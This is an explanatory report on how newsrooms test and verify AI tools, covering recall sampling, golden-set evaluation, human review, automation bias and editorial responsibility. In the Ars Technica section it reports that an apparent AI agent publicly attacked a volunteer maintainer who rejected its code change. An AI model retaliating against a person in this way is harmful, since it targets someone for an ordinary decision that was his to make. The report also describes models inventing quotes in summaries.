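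A plausible explanation is even weaker evidence. If a reporter asks a chatbot why the council renewed the contract, it may answer that changing suppliers in the middle of a school year is expensive. That is often true, but the council may never have considered it. An LLM generates explanations the same way it generates claims, so a convincing explanation mostly shows that the claim isn't absurd. It can still be useful if it mentions something the reporter can look up, such as the fee for ending the contract early.

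### What to check for each kind of output

| Output | What the reporter has to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Each statement she uses is right, and nothing important is missing | The original, including the parts the summary skips |
| Quotation | The person exists and said these words in this sense | The recording or text, the lines around the quote, the person |
| Lead | The record is correct, the matter is new, and there is no innocent explanation | The original record, earlier coverage, the people involved |
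| Angle | The facts behind it are true | Data, officials, the people affected |
| Diversity figure | What it counts, and how far the tool's errors shift it | A random sample of articles that people have labelled |

With a summary, the reporter needs to check only the statements she plans to use, so the work depends on the length of her story rather than the length of the meeting. Omissions are harder to catch, but she can compare the summary with the agenda, an independent list of topics that the council's staff wrote before the meeting. The agenda won't help her notice if the summary leaves out something that came up unexpectedly.

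Journalists exposed Peter Vandermeersch's fabricated quotes by checking the texts he cited and the people he quoted. CJR credits Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer who became suspicious of an article about one of CJR's special issues. The quotes were missing from the cited news articles and studies, and seven people confirmed that they had never made the statements attributed to them, according to Euronews (2026). Sometimes the speaker is invented too. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) describes a workshop that opened with examples of synthetic "experts" and reading lists of nonexistent books.

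Leads usually need the most work. On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of PDFs about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who died in prison while facing sex-trafficking charges. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool The New York Times built to search them. An LLM turned a reporter's question into database queries on the files, the newspaper's archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines. The reporter received a report with links to the documents and a comparison with earlier coverage.

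The developers cautioned reporters not to trust statistical claims, to treat the tool's reports as fallible, and to verify findings against the cited documents and always add original reporting. The caution about statistics makes sense for a collection like this one because the same page can appear in several releases under different reference numbers, so a count of emails that mention someone could easily include one email three times.

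Between February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the tool 4,500 questions. Of roughly 60 targeted reports, at least 20 contributed to published articles. Many of the queries that didn't lead to stories concerned living people and unproven allegations. Nguyen and colleagues write that most leads failed verification. A lead can fail because the tool misread a document, but it can also fail through no fault of the tool if the document contains an allegation that nobody can confirm.

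### One suggested angle, from press release to finding

An angle starts as a question, so the reporter first has to work out which facts would answer it. When given the New York zoning press release, Petridis and colleagues' tool suggested that people on low and middle incomes might not be able to afford the new homes. A reporter could pursue this as follows (the dollar figures are invented).

She starts with the passage in which the mayor's office promises affordable housing. It proves that the office made the promise but leaves open what "affordable" means. US housing programmes usually base their limits on the area median income, the midpoint of household incomes in a region. They typically treat a rent as affordable if it is at most 30% of a household's income.

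Next come the income data. Suppose the regional median is $120,000 and the plan reserves homes for households earning up to 80% of that, or $96,000. The highest rent that counts as affordable is then:

0.30 × $96,000 / 12 = $2,400 a month

If the median household in the rezoned neighbourhood earns $60,000, the most it can afford under the same rule is:

0.30 × $60,000 / 12 = $1,500 a month

The mayor's promise and the tool's suggestion could therefore both be right, but for different people. The neighbourhood's median household would have to spend 48% of its income on housing at the highest permitted rent.

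The reporter then takes this figure to the housing department. Officials may reply that the plan reserves some homes for poorer households, that tenants can use rent vouchers, or that new homes will bring down rents across the city. She can look up the reserved homes and the voucher rules. She can't verify the rent forecast in advance, but she can ask what evidence supports it and find out what happened to rents after earlier rezonings. She should attribute the forecast to whoever made it.

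Tenants and recent applicants may know about problems that aren't in the income data. A nurse might have earned too much for one group of apartments and too little for another. Her payslip and rejection letters would confirm her account, but the reporter would need the department's records to learn how often this happens.

By this point, the reporter has narrowed "the homes may be unaffordable" to a specific statement about a rent, an income and a neighbourhood. If the city hasn't set any rents yet, she can't verify it. Her finding might then be that the plan promises affordable homes without limiting what they cost.

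### Checking what the tool set aside

A reporter can verify every document a tool flags and still miss relevant ones it didn't flag. To estimate how many the tool missed, she has to read a sample of the unflagged documents.

In another invented example, a tool sorts 100,000 council emails, flags 6,000 and sets aside the other 94,000. Reporters read a random 500 of those 94,000 and find nothing relevant. The tool may still have missed relevant emails, because the reporters read only a small part of what it set aside.

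Let p be the share of the discarded emails that are relevant. A randomly chosen email is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all 500 are irrelevant is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

And 0.6% of 94,000 emails is about 560. For other sample sizes, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which a clean sample of n documents gives a limit of roughly 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

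| Discarded emails read, none relevant | Limit on the share missed | Limit on the number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 2,800 |
| 500 | 0.6% | About 560 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 280 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 94 |

The limit of 560 is an upper bound, and the tool may well have missed nothing. But a sample of 500 with no relevant emails can't rule out 560 misses, and if the flagged emails include 1,000 relevant ones, that many misses would mean a recall of only 64%. If the sample contains one relevant email, the limit rises to about 890. The reporters should then look at why the tool missed that email, perhaps because the writer used a nickname for the company, and search for others like it.

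Sampling works well when the story depends on a total, such as how many complaints the council received, but it is a poor way to find one damning message. If there is one among the 94,000 discarded emails, a sample of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Searching for particular names and dates, or asking someone who worked there what to look for, is a better use of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues checked both outcomes of a similar decision in the Epstein files. Their software compared each page with its closest match and flagged it as a duplicate if the similarity score was at least 0.92. One person then labelled 400 pairs of pages. The team included extra pairs with scores near the cutoff and weighted the results by the number of pages in each range of scores.

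Among the pages that the software hadn't flagged, 1.4% were duplicates. There were about two million such pages, so the software had missed roughly 29,000 duplicates. Its recall was 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 100%. The interval is wide because 1.4% of the roughly 190 unflagged pairs in the sample is only two or three pairs.

Wrongly flagging a page as a duplicate could hide news, whereas missing a duplicate mainly wastes a reporter's time. Only 28% of the flagged pages were duplicates, and about 450,000 were not. Nguyen and colleagues' example query leaves flagged pages out of the results. Some false matches were copies of the same page with different redactions, so one copy might show a name that the other hides.

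Nguyen and colleagues chose the cutoff to remove as many repeats as possible during a breaking story. They also point out that many false matches share a form or layout that may interest reporters. This is a good reason to show such pages as related documents, but a weak reason to leave them out of a search.

### Testing a tool before adopting it

Newsrooms have little published research to help them choose a tool. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, October 2026), a review for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that researchers have written widely about uses of AI in journalism but paid little attention to methods for evaluating the tools. The existing research doesn't address the business side at all, so the review begins with lessons from other fields.

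In a note published with the review, CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, lists questions that need research, including how well human review and correction work, how effective the interfaces are, and how to adjust an evaluation when the model changes. Some newsrooms may have tested these things without publishing the results. Mitchell acknowledges that researchers may need access to news organisations' internal workings to answer these questions.

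Trying a few chatbots and picking the best answer isn't an adequate test. Florent Daudens of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, told CJR that this evaluates only "a stylistic preference" and can't show which summary is more accurate. AI companies' own benchmarks don't help much either because, according to CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*, they rarely measure what matters in a newsroom.

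A newsroom that wants a tool to read council minutes should therefore test it on its own council's minutes. Reporters could build a golden set by picking the minutes of 200 meetings at random and marking every vote, condition and contract in them. They should use half while writing the prompt and save the other half for the final test, so that they don't judge the prompt on the documents they tuned it to.

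A random selection may contain few awkward cases. In *From Vibes to Scores*, a training session for journalists, Soma recommends creating some on purpose. The newsroom lists four or five ways the inputs can vary, then combines them into about 100 examples. For a tool that sorts readers' tips, the list might include the length of the tip, the sender's command of English, and whether the sender is a conspiracy theorist. These examples help find the tool's weaknesses, but because they weren't picked at random, the share it gets wrong isn't its error rate on ordinary tips.

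Soma advises scoring results with simple code wherever possible. A script can count bullet points or confirm from the log that a program sent an email. An LLM can score results that require judgement, but it should give only a pass or a fail for one specific kind of error, and people have to check that its scores match their own.

The acceptable number of errors depends on the use. For direct quotes, a newsroom can insist on no errors, because a script can compare every quote with the original. A tool that finds leads can be wrong about half of what it flags if reporters have time to open everything, but it must miss few real leads. In a diversity audit, a steady error distorts comparisons less than one that changes from year to year.

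The rule of three also shows how large a test must be. A tool that makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen documents could still make mistakes in about 3% of all documents. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the newsroom needs about 300 documents without a mistake, which is more than many small newsrooms could label. They could share a golden set with other newsrooms that cover similar councils, or set a looser limit and check more of the output by hand.

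Each document should go through the tool several times. If the tool leaves out the March inspection in three runs out of ten, a single run has a 70% chance of including it, so a one-run test would probably miss the problem. With five runs, the chance that all of them include it falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

The trial should cover the reporters as well as the tool. *Domain-Specific Evaluation Strategies for AI in Journalism* (2024) proposes evaluating both an AI system's output and how people interact with the system. A newsroom could record how often reporters open the cited page and how long their checks take. If reading the meeting minutes takes an hour and checking the summary takes 50 minutes, the tool saves very little time. Whether the tool saves time is also part of the business question that CNTI found no research on.

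The newsroom should repeat the test whenever someone edits the prompt or the vendor changes the model, and also at regular intervals in case the vendor changes something without announcing it. It should compare results on individual documents as well as total scores. If the old and new models each get 190 of 200 documents right but fail on different ones, reporters who have learned to watch for the old mistakes will face ten new ones even though the score hasn't changed.

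### The invented quotes in Ars Technica

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library that he helps maintain as a volunteer. The change came from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent. A post on the agent's website then attacked him for "gatekeeping". Shambaugh described the incident on his blog, and Ars Technica published an article about it on February 13.

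Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, had pasted the blog post into ChatGPT and published its paraphrase as Shambaugh's own words. In a public statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he had first tried an experimental tool meant to extract word-for-word passages and list them for his outline. The tool wouldn't process the post, which mentioned harassment.

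The article quoted Shambaugh as saying that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that this sentence appears nowhere on his blog. It sounds like something he might have written, so an editor who checked only for plausibility would have let it through.

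In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him. He guessed that its reporters had asked ChatGPT to fetch quotes from his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that ChatGPT had invented some when it couldn't open the page. His guess was sensible, but it conflicts with Edwards's account, in which ChatGPT had the text.

Even the date of the withdrawal needs checking. 404 Media reports that Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday, while TheWrap says it did so two days later. A reader's comment on Shambaugh's post quotes an Ars Technica staff member announcing the withdrawal on Friday afternoon, so TheWrap may have used the date of the editor's note, published on Sunday. In that note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised and said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

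Edwards acknowledged that he hadn't compared the quotes with the blog post. Searching the post for each quote would have exposed the problem within a minute, whatever caused the error. A newsroom could automate this with a script that searches the linked page or transcript for every quoted passage in a draft. The script would also flag accurate quotes from interviews without a transcript, and reporters would have to check those against their notes.

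Edwards could have done the search with almost no effort because he already had the post open. His co-author, Kyle Orland, who had no part in the error, would have had to find and read the post first. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) similarly describes checking as taking little effort for whoever did the work.

Even accurate quotes would not have verified the article's main claim, presented as fact in the headline, that an AI agent had published the attack. 404 Media's reporter wrote to Shambaugh and to an email address apparently linked to the agent, got no reply from either, and concluded that nobody could tell from the available information whether an agent had acted alone or a person was behind it. Shambaugh's blog was good evidence of what he believed, but he hadn't seen who or what wrote the attack.

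## When human review catches errors

In human review, a person checks AI output before anyone uses it. Many newsrooms call this keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different amounts of work.

Different kinds of human review catch different errors. Suppose an editor receives an AI summary of the school-cleaning vote. She could read it and approve it if nothing looks wrong. She could check each statement against the minutes. Or she could redo the work by reading the minutes, listing what matters and comparing her list with the summary.

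| | Invented price | Councillor's belief stated as fact | Missing inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Only if the price looks odd | Unlikely | Only if she already knows about it |
| Checking | Yes | Yes, if she reads the whole passage | Only by chance |
| Redoing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she puts it on her own list |

Many newsroom AI policies stress supervision but rarely explain how it should work in practice, according to the Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* A newsroom could comply with such a policy by approving everything without checking it. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," Veronika Macurova Krizova, Responsible AI and Strategy Officer at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute.

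### What a reviewer needs

The argument for relying on human review has four premises:

1. The reviewer can recognise the error.
2. She has enough time to look for it.
3. She stays alert while she looks.
4. She can stop publication when she finds it.

An error gets through if any one of these premises fails. If each held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, review would catch about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

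### Checking a summary of your own story

The most favourable evidence comes from Norway. In 2026, Christoph Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, asked people at three news organisations what human review costs them. He makes clear that he isn't a neutral observer. The media group Schibsted and its regional daily Bergens Tidende help fund his research centre, and he is preparing a grant application with the third organisation, a small local paper called Fjell-Ljom. Nobody had measured the cost, so Trattner relied on estimates.

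Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. AI isn't currently allowed to write these stories, but it writes a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. The newspaper's development editor estimates that checking takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write a short version by hand.

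The editor's check takes another minute or two. If the editor would check a handwritten version just as carefully, the tool saves the reporter at least a minute or so per story. If the editor checks the text only because AI wrote it, the two checks could take up to four minutes together, and the tool might save no time.

The development editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix. Usually the grammar is clumsy, or the text leaves out the point the reporter considers most important. He told Trattner that hallucinations "almost never" occur, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. Reporters there can catch omissions because they already know what the story should contain.

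That knowledge has limits. If a reporter mistakenly wrote that the council had renewed the contract for three years instead of two, the AI would probably repeat the mistake and she would approve it. She would have to check the council's minutes to catch the error.

Trattner contrasts Bergens Tidende with office work. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, people spent nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them on rework. In another survey of 1,150 US employees, each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. These are self-reports about longer documents, so the comparison is loose. Trattner's plausible explanation for the difference is that in an office, the check often falls to someone who didn't do the original work and first has to find out what a right answer would look like.

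### Checking a summary of documents nobody has read

A reporter with a summary of council minutes she hasn't read is in the same position as that office worker. She doesn't know what the summary should contain, and finding out takes most of the time she hoped to save.

A three-hour meeting at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of about 27,000 words, which takes nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the summary contains 20 statements with links to their source passages, and each takes a minute to check, a reporter can check them all in 20 minutes. But she won't find omissions this way. For those, she needs the transcript or someone who was at the meeting.

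There may also be more errors to find. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common". She was talking about AI-generated content in general, while the editor at Bergens Tidende was talking about summaries of finished news stories. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, or that a checker who knows the material may spot them faster, but he can't separate the two effects.

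Fjell-Ljom's experience supports the first explanation. Since January 2026, the newspaper has used AI in its daily work on several hundred stories, including to summarise documents. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, Vold (2026) and a fellow editor at the newspaper report that the models invented quotes, mixed up dates and sums, missed important context and stated conclusions with more certainty than the sources justified. Several times, when the editors asked for a summary of some meeting minutes, the models included quotes, although the minutes contained none.

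The content of those quotes wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Even an editor who checked the facts might have left the quotation marks in.

The two newspapers' results aren't directly comparable. Fjell-Ljom now runs models from the French company Mistral on its own computer to protect its sources, and Vold acknowledges that local models aren't always as strong. Some of Fjell-Ljom's extra errors may come from the model rather than the task. Even with a better model, a reporter would have to read a document to know what is in it.

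The Bergens Tidende result probably applies to a reporter who sat through a council meeting and then gets an AI summary of it. It is a poor guide to cases where a tool summarizes 100,000 emails that no reporter has read.

### Staying alert

A reviewer who has the knowledge and time to catch a wrong answer can still accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when other evidence, or a little thought, would show that it's wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose a broader term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

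Three experiments with 1,372 participants used seven questions from a test designed to provoke a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those who had the chatbot used it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

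The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation helps. Half the participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right.

| Share of correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
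| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave express the gap between the last two columns as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √0.710 − 2 arcsin √0.315 ≈ 0.81

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77% in the first experiment, although about half of its answers were wrong.

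The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. That 14-point drop is an average that includes people who never opened the chatbot. If having it available made no difference to them, the drop among the 52.8% who used it was about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528), which is still large.

Reward and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But wrong advice still lowered these people's scores by about 19 points from their unaided level, compared with 12 points for people without a reward. This comparison is rough because the unaided scores in this experiment rest on one question per person. Motivated people seem to have given better answers in general, but bad advice could still mislead them.

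The second experiment imposed a 30-second limit on some participants. This didn't reliably change how often they followed wrong advice, but it left them less able to work out the answer themselves. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered the share of correct answers from 20% to 12% when the chatbot was wrong.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a newsroom. The participants were solving puzzles, whereas a reviewer's job is to find mistakes. A newspaper would also soon stop using a tool that was wrong half the time. The experiments measured which answers people gave, not how hard they thought about them, so some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, though the result for a newsroom would be the same.

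A related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when they were rewarded for accuracy. "I don't know" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can say, because it leads someone to call a source and check. But the AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right.

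### Reliable tools and rare errors

Better tools make fewer errors, but they can also make reviewers less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half saw marks supposedly made by a robot that had inspected the boards first. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects went unmarked in the last quarter. Students who saw the marks found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

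Both groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at about the same area. The students with the robot seem to have kept inspecting but paid less attention to what they saw. If reviewers behave like this, a newsroom can't tell from its logs whether a check was good. A record that the reporter opened the cited page for 30 seconds shows only that the page was on her screen. The experiment was small, though, and the difference appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

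People also tend to miss things that rarely occur. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in airport security and breast cancer screening. It could matter even at Bergens Tidende. If one short version in ten needs a fix, a reporter who writes one story a day will see a flawed one about every two weeks, and a hallucination much less often.

### The power to stop publication

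A reviewer who finds an error also has to be able to act on it. In the student newsroom that Wang and colleagues studied, the editor could send a video back or refuse to publish it, and she published only 16 of the 26 videos. She found 15 major problems, each of which required refilming the whole video, and 19 minor ones. She attributed 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones to the AI.

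The students had in a sense already reviewed this material, because they had to speak the lines on camera. They still included poor attributions like "a little bird told me". When asked why, they typically replied, "I guess it seemed OK."

The study shows that a second person with the authority to reject work can catch many problems that the first person accepted. The counts don't show that the AI made more mistakes than the students would have made without it, because the students used the tool for most of the videos and the editor attributed any error in an AI-drafted script to the AI, even if a student had edited the script afterwards. The study is also weak evidence about factual errors, since most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity.

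That authority does little good if nobody has time to use it, as with Reuters's fastest financial alerts or a chatbot that answers readers directly.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose a tool produces 100 flawed items and the first reviewer catches 80. The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the other 20 she catches. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 4 flawed items, while one who shares the first reviewer's blind spots and catches only 30% leaves 14.

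| | Independent | Shares blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items left by the first reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Caught by the second reviewer | 16 | 6 |
| Still flawed at publication | 4 | 14 |
| Second reviewer's time per catch, at two minutes an item | About 2 hours | About 5½ hours |

A newsroom that tested its reviewers one at a time couldn't tell these cases apart. If the second reviewer checked all 100 flawed items by herself, she could catch 80 in either case. But if she tends to miss the same items as the first reviewer, 74 of her 80 would be items that the first reviewer also catches.

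*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested pairs of people searching noisy images for a hidden letter. In the first of two experiments, neither person could see the other's marks. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Two independent searchers with that success rate should find 1 − 0.6², or about 64%, and the pairs found 71%.

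In the second experiment, the second searcher in each pair saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were reliable until the final quarter of the session, when they disappeared. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first searchers. Yet in the final quarter, pairs found 6.1 of nine targets on average, while people working alone found 3.2. So a second check helped even when the second searcher spent less time than the first.

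Newsrooms shouldn't expect the same gain. The pairs in these experiments were strangers looking for a letter, and a target one person missed wasn't especially hard for the other to find. But two journalists reading the same summary may both accept a claim because it's well written and fits what they already believe. Cymek also cites an earlier experiment closer to editing, in which people checked documents for errors. When a highly reliable colleague had gone first, the second person spent less time checking and missed more errors.

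Giving the two reviewers different jobs should help. A reporter could check each statement in the summary against the minutes. An editor who hasn't seen the summary could skim the minutes for anything important, then look for it in the summary. This will take the editor longer than reading the summary, but she is much less likely to repeat the reporter's mistakes.

### Automatic checks first

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, AI suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

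The rejection rate alone doesn't show the second model's precision or recall. Low precision would matter less here, because wrongly rejecting a headline does little harm when a model can write another in seconds.

Fjell-Ljom added a step in which the model checks the quotes in its own answer. Vold reports that this reduced the problem of invented quotes but doesn't say how many there were before and after. The paper's broader policy is to use fixed rules instead of generative AI wherever they can do the job. For quotes, that would mean a script that searches the minutes for each one.

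How much automatic checks help depends on which errors they remove. If a script removes 60 of the 100 flawed items in the earlier example before the reviewer starts, and she still catches 80% of the remaining 40, only 8 get through instead of 20. But a script is best at finding simple errors, like a wrong date, and the reviewer might have caught all 60 herself. In that case she catches 20 of the remaining 40 and 20 still get through, so the script saves her time without making the result more accurate.

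She may also check less carefully because the script has already checked the text. Her catch rate on the remaining 40 errors would have to fall below 50% before the newsroom published more errors than it did without the script. In the circuit board experiment, the robot's help reduced the catch rate by about a fifth. If her catch rate fell from 80% by the same proportion, to roughly 62%, about 15 errors would get through, compared with 20 without the script.

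### Planted errors and limits on workload

Because real weapons are rare, airport security inserts fake images of them into X-ray scans. A newsroom could similarly hide, say, 20 summaries with known errors among the real ones each month. If reviewers catch 14, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 20 points. Reviewers would also learn what they had missed, which is some of the feedback that seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including omissions, and the newsroom needs a foolproof way to remove them before publication.

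The Indian news site Scroll has instead limited how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, told the Reuters Institute that people were getting fatigued from going through such text with a "fine-tooth comb", including material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. Annika Ruoranen, the former Responsible AI lead at Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, worried that the extra work fell on middle managers who were already overloaded.

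The main argument for a limit is that editors don't have time to check everything properly. If a proper check takes six minutes, an editor with two hours a day can review 20 items. If the tool produces 60, she can give each one two minutes or leave 40 unread. A limit prevents the rushed checks, but it reduces errors only if the newsroom holds back the other 40 instead of publishing them unreviewed. The Reuters Institute article is good evidence that review tires people, but it doesn't give the size of Scroll's limit or its effect on errors, so it doesn't show whether limits solve the problem.

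### Patterns that no single text shows

Even the most careful reviewer cannot detect some problems from a single text. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns more often than female ones. Calling a doctor "he" may be reasonable in one text, so the bias shows only when someone counts the pronouns in 10,000 texts. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, also wants people to review individual items and look for patterns across a tool's whole output.

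Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, compared the political stance of news articles with that of the summaries browsers generate for readers. They collected 41,331 summaries from tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, covering 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets, and used an LLM to label the stance of each article and summary. On average, 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, but only 22.6% of articles hostile to Republicans did. The difference appeared in all three browsers. For articles about Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

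A reviewer looking for false statements would have had no reason to reject most of these summaries. On average, only 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article, though another 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Toning down a partisan article may also be sensible in any particular case.

Noticing the imbalance takes a large sample. With 20 articles of each kind, the expected counts are about 8 toned-down summaries in one group and 4 or 5 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size at the usual significance level, an editor would need about 95 articles of each kind. An editor who reads a few summaries a day is unlikely to keep count of them in her head.

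Finding a pattern also doesn't reveal its cause. After reading some of the articles, Xia and colleagues concluded that the gap may simply reflect how the articles expressed their views. For example, an article might praise a politician with adjectives, which a summary drops, but criticise one by reporting a scandal, which a summary keeps. To test this, a newsroom could give the tool matched articles that differ only in the party they mention.

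Checks across many texts usually come too late to stop the first biased ones, and they can't identify an individual invented quote. They also depend on someone choosing the right thing to count. A team that compares only pronouns won't notice that its summaries keep dropping the names of residents who spoke at council meetings.

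## Who answers for the result: editorial responsibility, policies and disclosure

Editorial responsibility is the duty of a named person or organisation to answer for what an outlet publishes. For example, if a reader discovers that a newspaper's AI summaries of council meetings keep dropping the names of residents who spoke, she needs someone at the newspaper who has to explain the omission and can correct it, whether or not she knows who wrote the prompt. This duty is separate from three other roles.

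| Role | In the school-cleaning story |
|---|---|
| Doing the work | An LLM summarises the minutes, and a reporter writes the article |
| Reviewing it | An editor checks the article against the minutes |
| Controlling the tool | The supplier decides how the model works and when to change it |
| Answering for it | The publisher, or an editor whom the publisher names |

A newspaper has to correct errors in an article even if they arose because an editor skipped a check or a supplier suddenly changed its AI model. When one reporter's mistake led Ars Technica to publish invented quotes, the site retracted the article in its own name. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) called the publication of the quotes "a serious failure of our standards" and acknowledged that the article had breached the site's existing written AI policy.

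Responsibility also differs from blame. In an interview for CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), Laura Zelenko of Bloomberg News says one of Bloomberg's core principles is that every journalist is responsible for every word they publish. That gives reporters a good reason to check. But if a publisher gives an editor more to review than she has time to check, the publisher deserves most of the blame for what she misses.

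### Answering for a selection nobody can inspect

Suppose nobody in the newsroom can explain why the tool that flagged 6,000 of 100,000 council emails passed over the rest. An editor may then seem unable to answer for the selection, because answering for something means giving reasons.

Editors already answer for many choices they can't inspect. A reporter who comes back from a meeting and calls it dull may not be able to explain her judgement fully, and her editor wasn't there, but the editor can question her and rely on her record. Testing a tool on a golden set and sampling the emails it discards can give it something like a record. Questioning the tool is much less useful, because an LLM's explanations are weak evidence.

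An editor can answer for how well a tool selects material without knowing its criteria. That is enough for an article about emails that reporters have read and verified, but a sentence like "the council received no other complaints" also depends on the emails the tool set aside. To publish that sentence, the editor needs evidence about the discarded emails or has to tell readers that this evidence is missing.

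The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of press publications. An editor who chooses stories from a tool's list of leads still has that control over what the newspaper prints, but she has much less over which subjects the tool leaves off the list.

### Three arrangements

In August 2026, the Reuters Institute described three approaches to governing AI, based on conversations with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries.

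In some newsrooms, journalists use tools like ChatGPT without a policy or oversight, often because nobody has time to organise them. The publisher is still responsible for the articles but may not know which tools its reporters used, so the cause of an error could be hard to find.

Other newsrooms start with guidelines, a committee drawn from several departments, and human review. Reuters has such a committee, chaired by its editor-in-chief. According to CJR's guide, it meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards before approving them, and Reuters can switch a tool off. The Wall Street Journal's task force deliberately includes sceptics and aims to review the rules every six months.

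Some larger organisations have staff dedicated to overseeing AI. Czech Television appointed Veronika Macurova Krizova, an intellectual property lawyer, in January 2026 to oversee AI governance, training and ethical use. At the BBC, James Fletcher's team covers risk, policy and the evaluation of AI systems, while a separate Editorial Policy unit is in charge of the editorial principles. Fletcher wants decisions about AI to work like the BBC's other editorial decisions, which thousands of people make themselves, asking a central team when they need help.

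The BBC's division of labour makes sense insofar as specialists can run tests that a programme editor can't, such as trying a translation tool on 10,000 texts. The danger is that editors will treat approval of a tool as approval of everything it produces. The Reuters Institute's interviews don't show how common each arrangement is or which one prevents the most errors.

### What policies cover

CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of research on these policies, warns that newsrooms may have updated their rules since the studies it covers. The policies studied prioritized transparency, human supervision and human verification of output. CNTI found them poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases built into outside suppliers' tools. That is a serious gap for tools that find leads, because a rule to check the output doesn't cover what the tool left out.

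CJR's guide advises newsrooms to agree on their values before drafting a policy, to train staff, and to review the policy regularly. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia University, also recommends rotating committee members "so that they don't get too much power".

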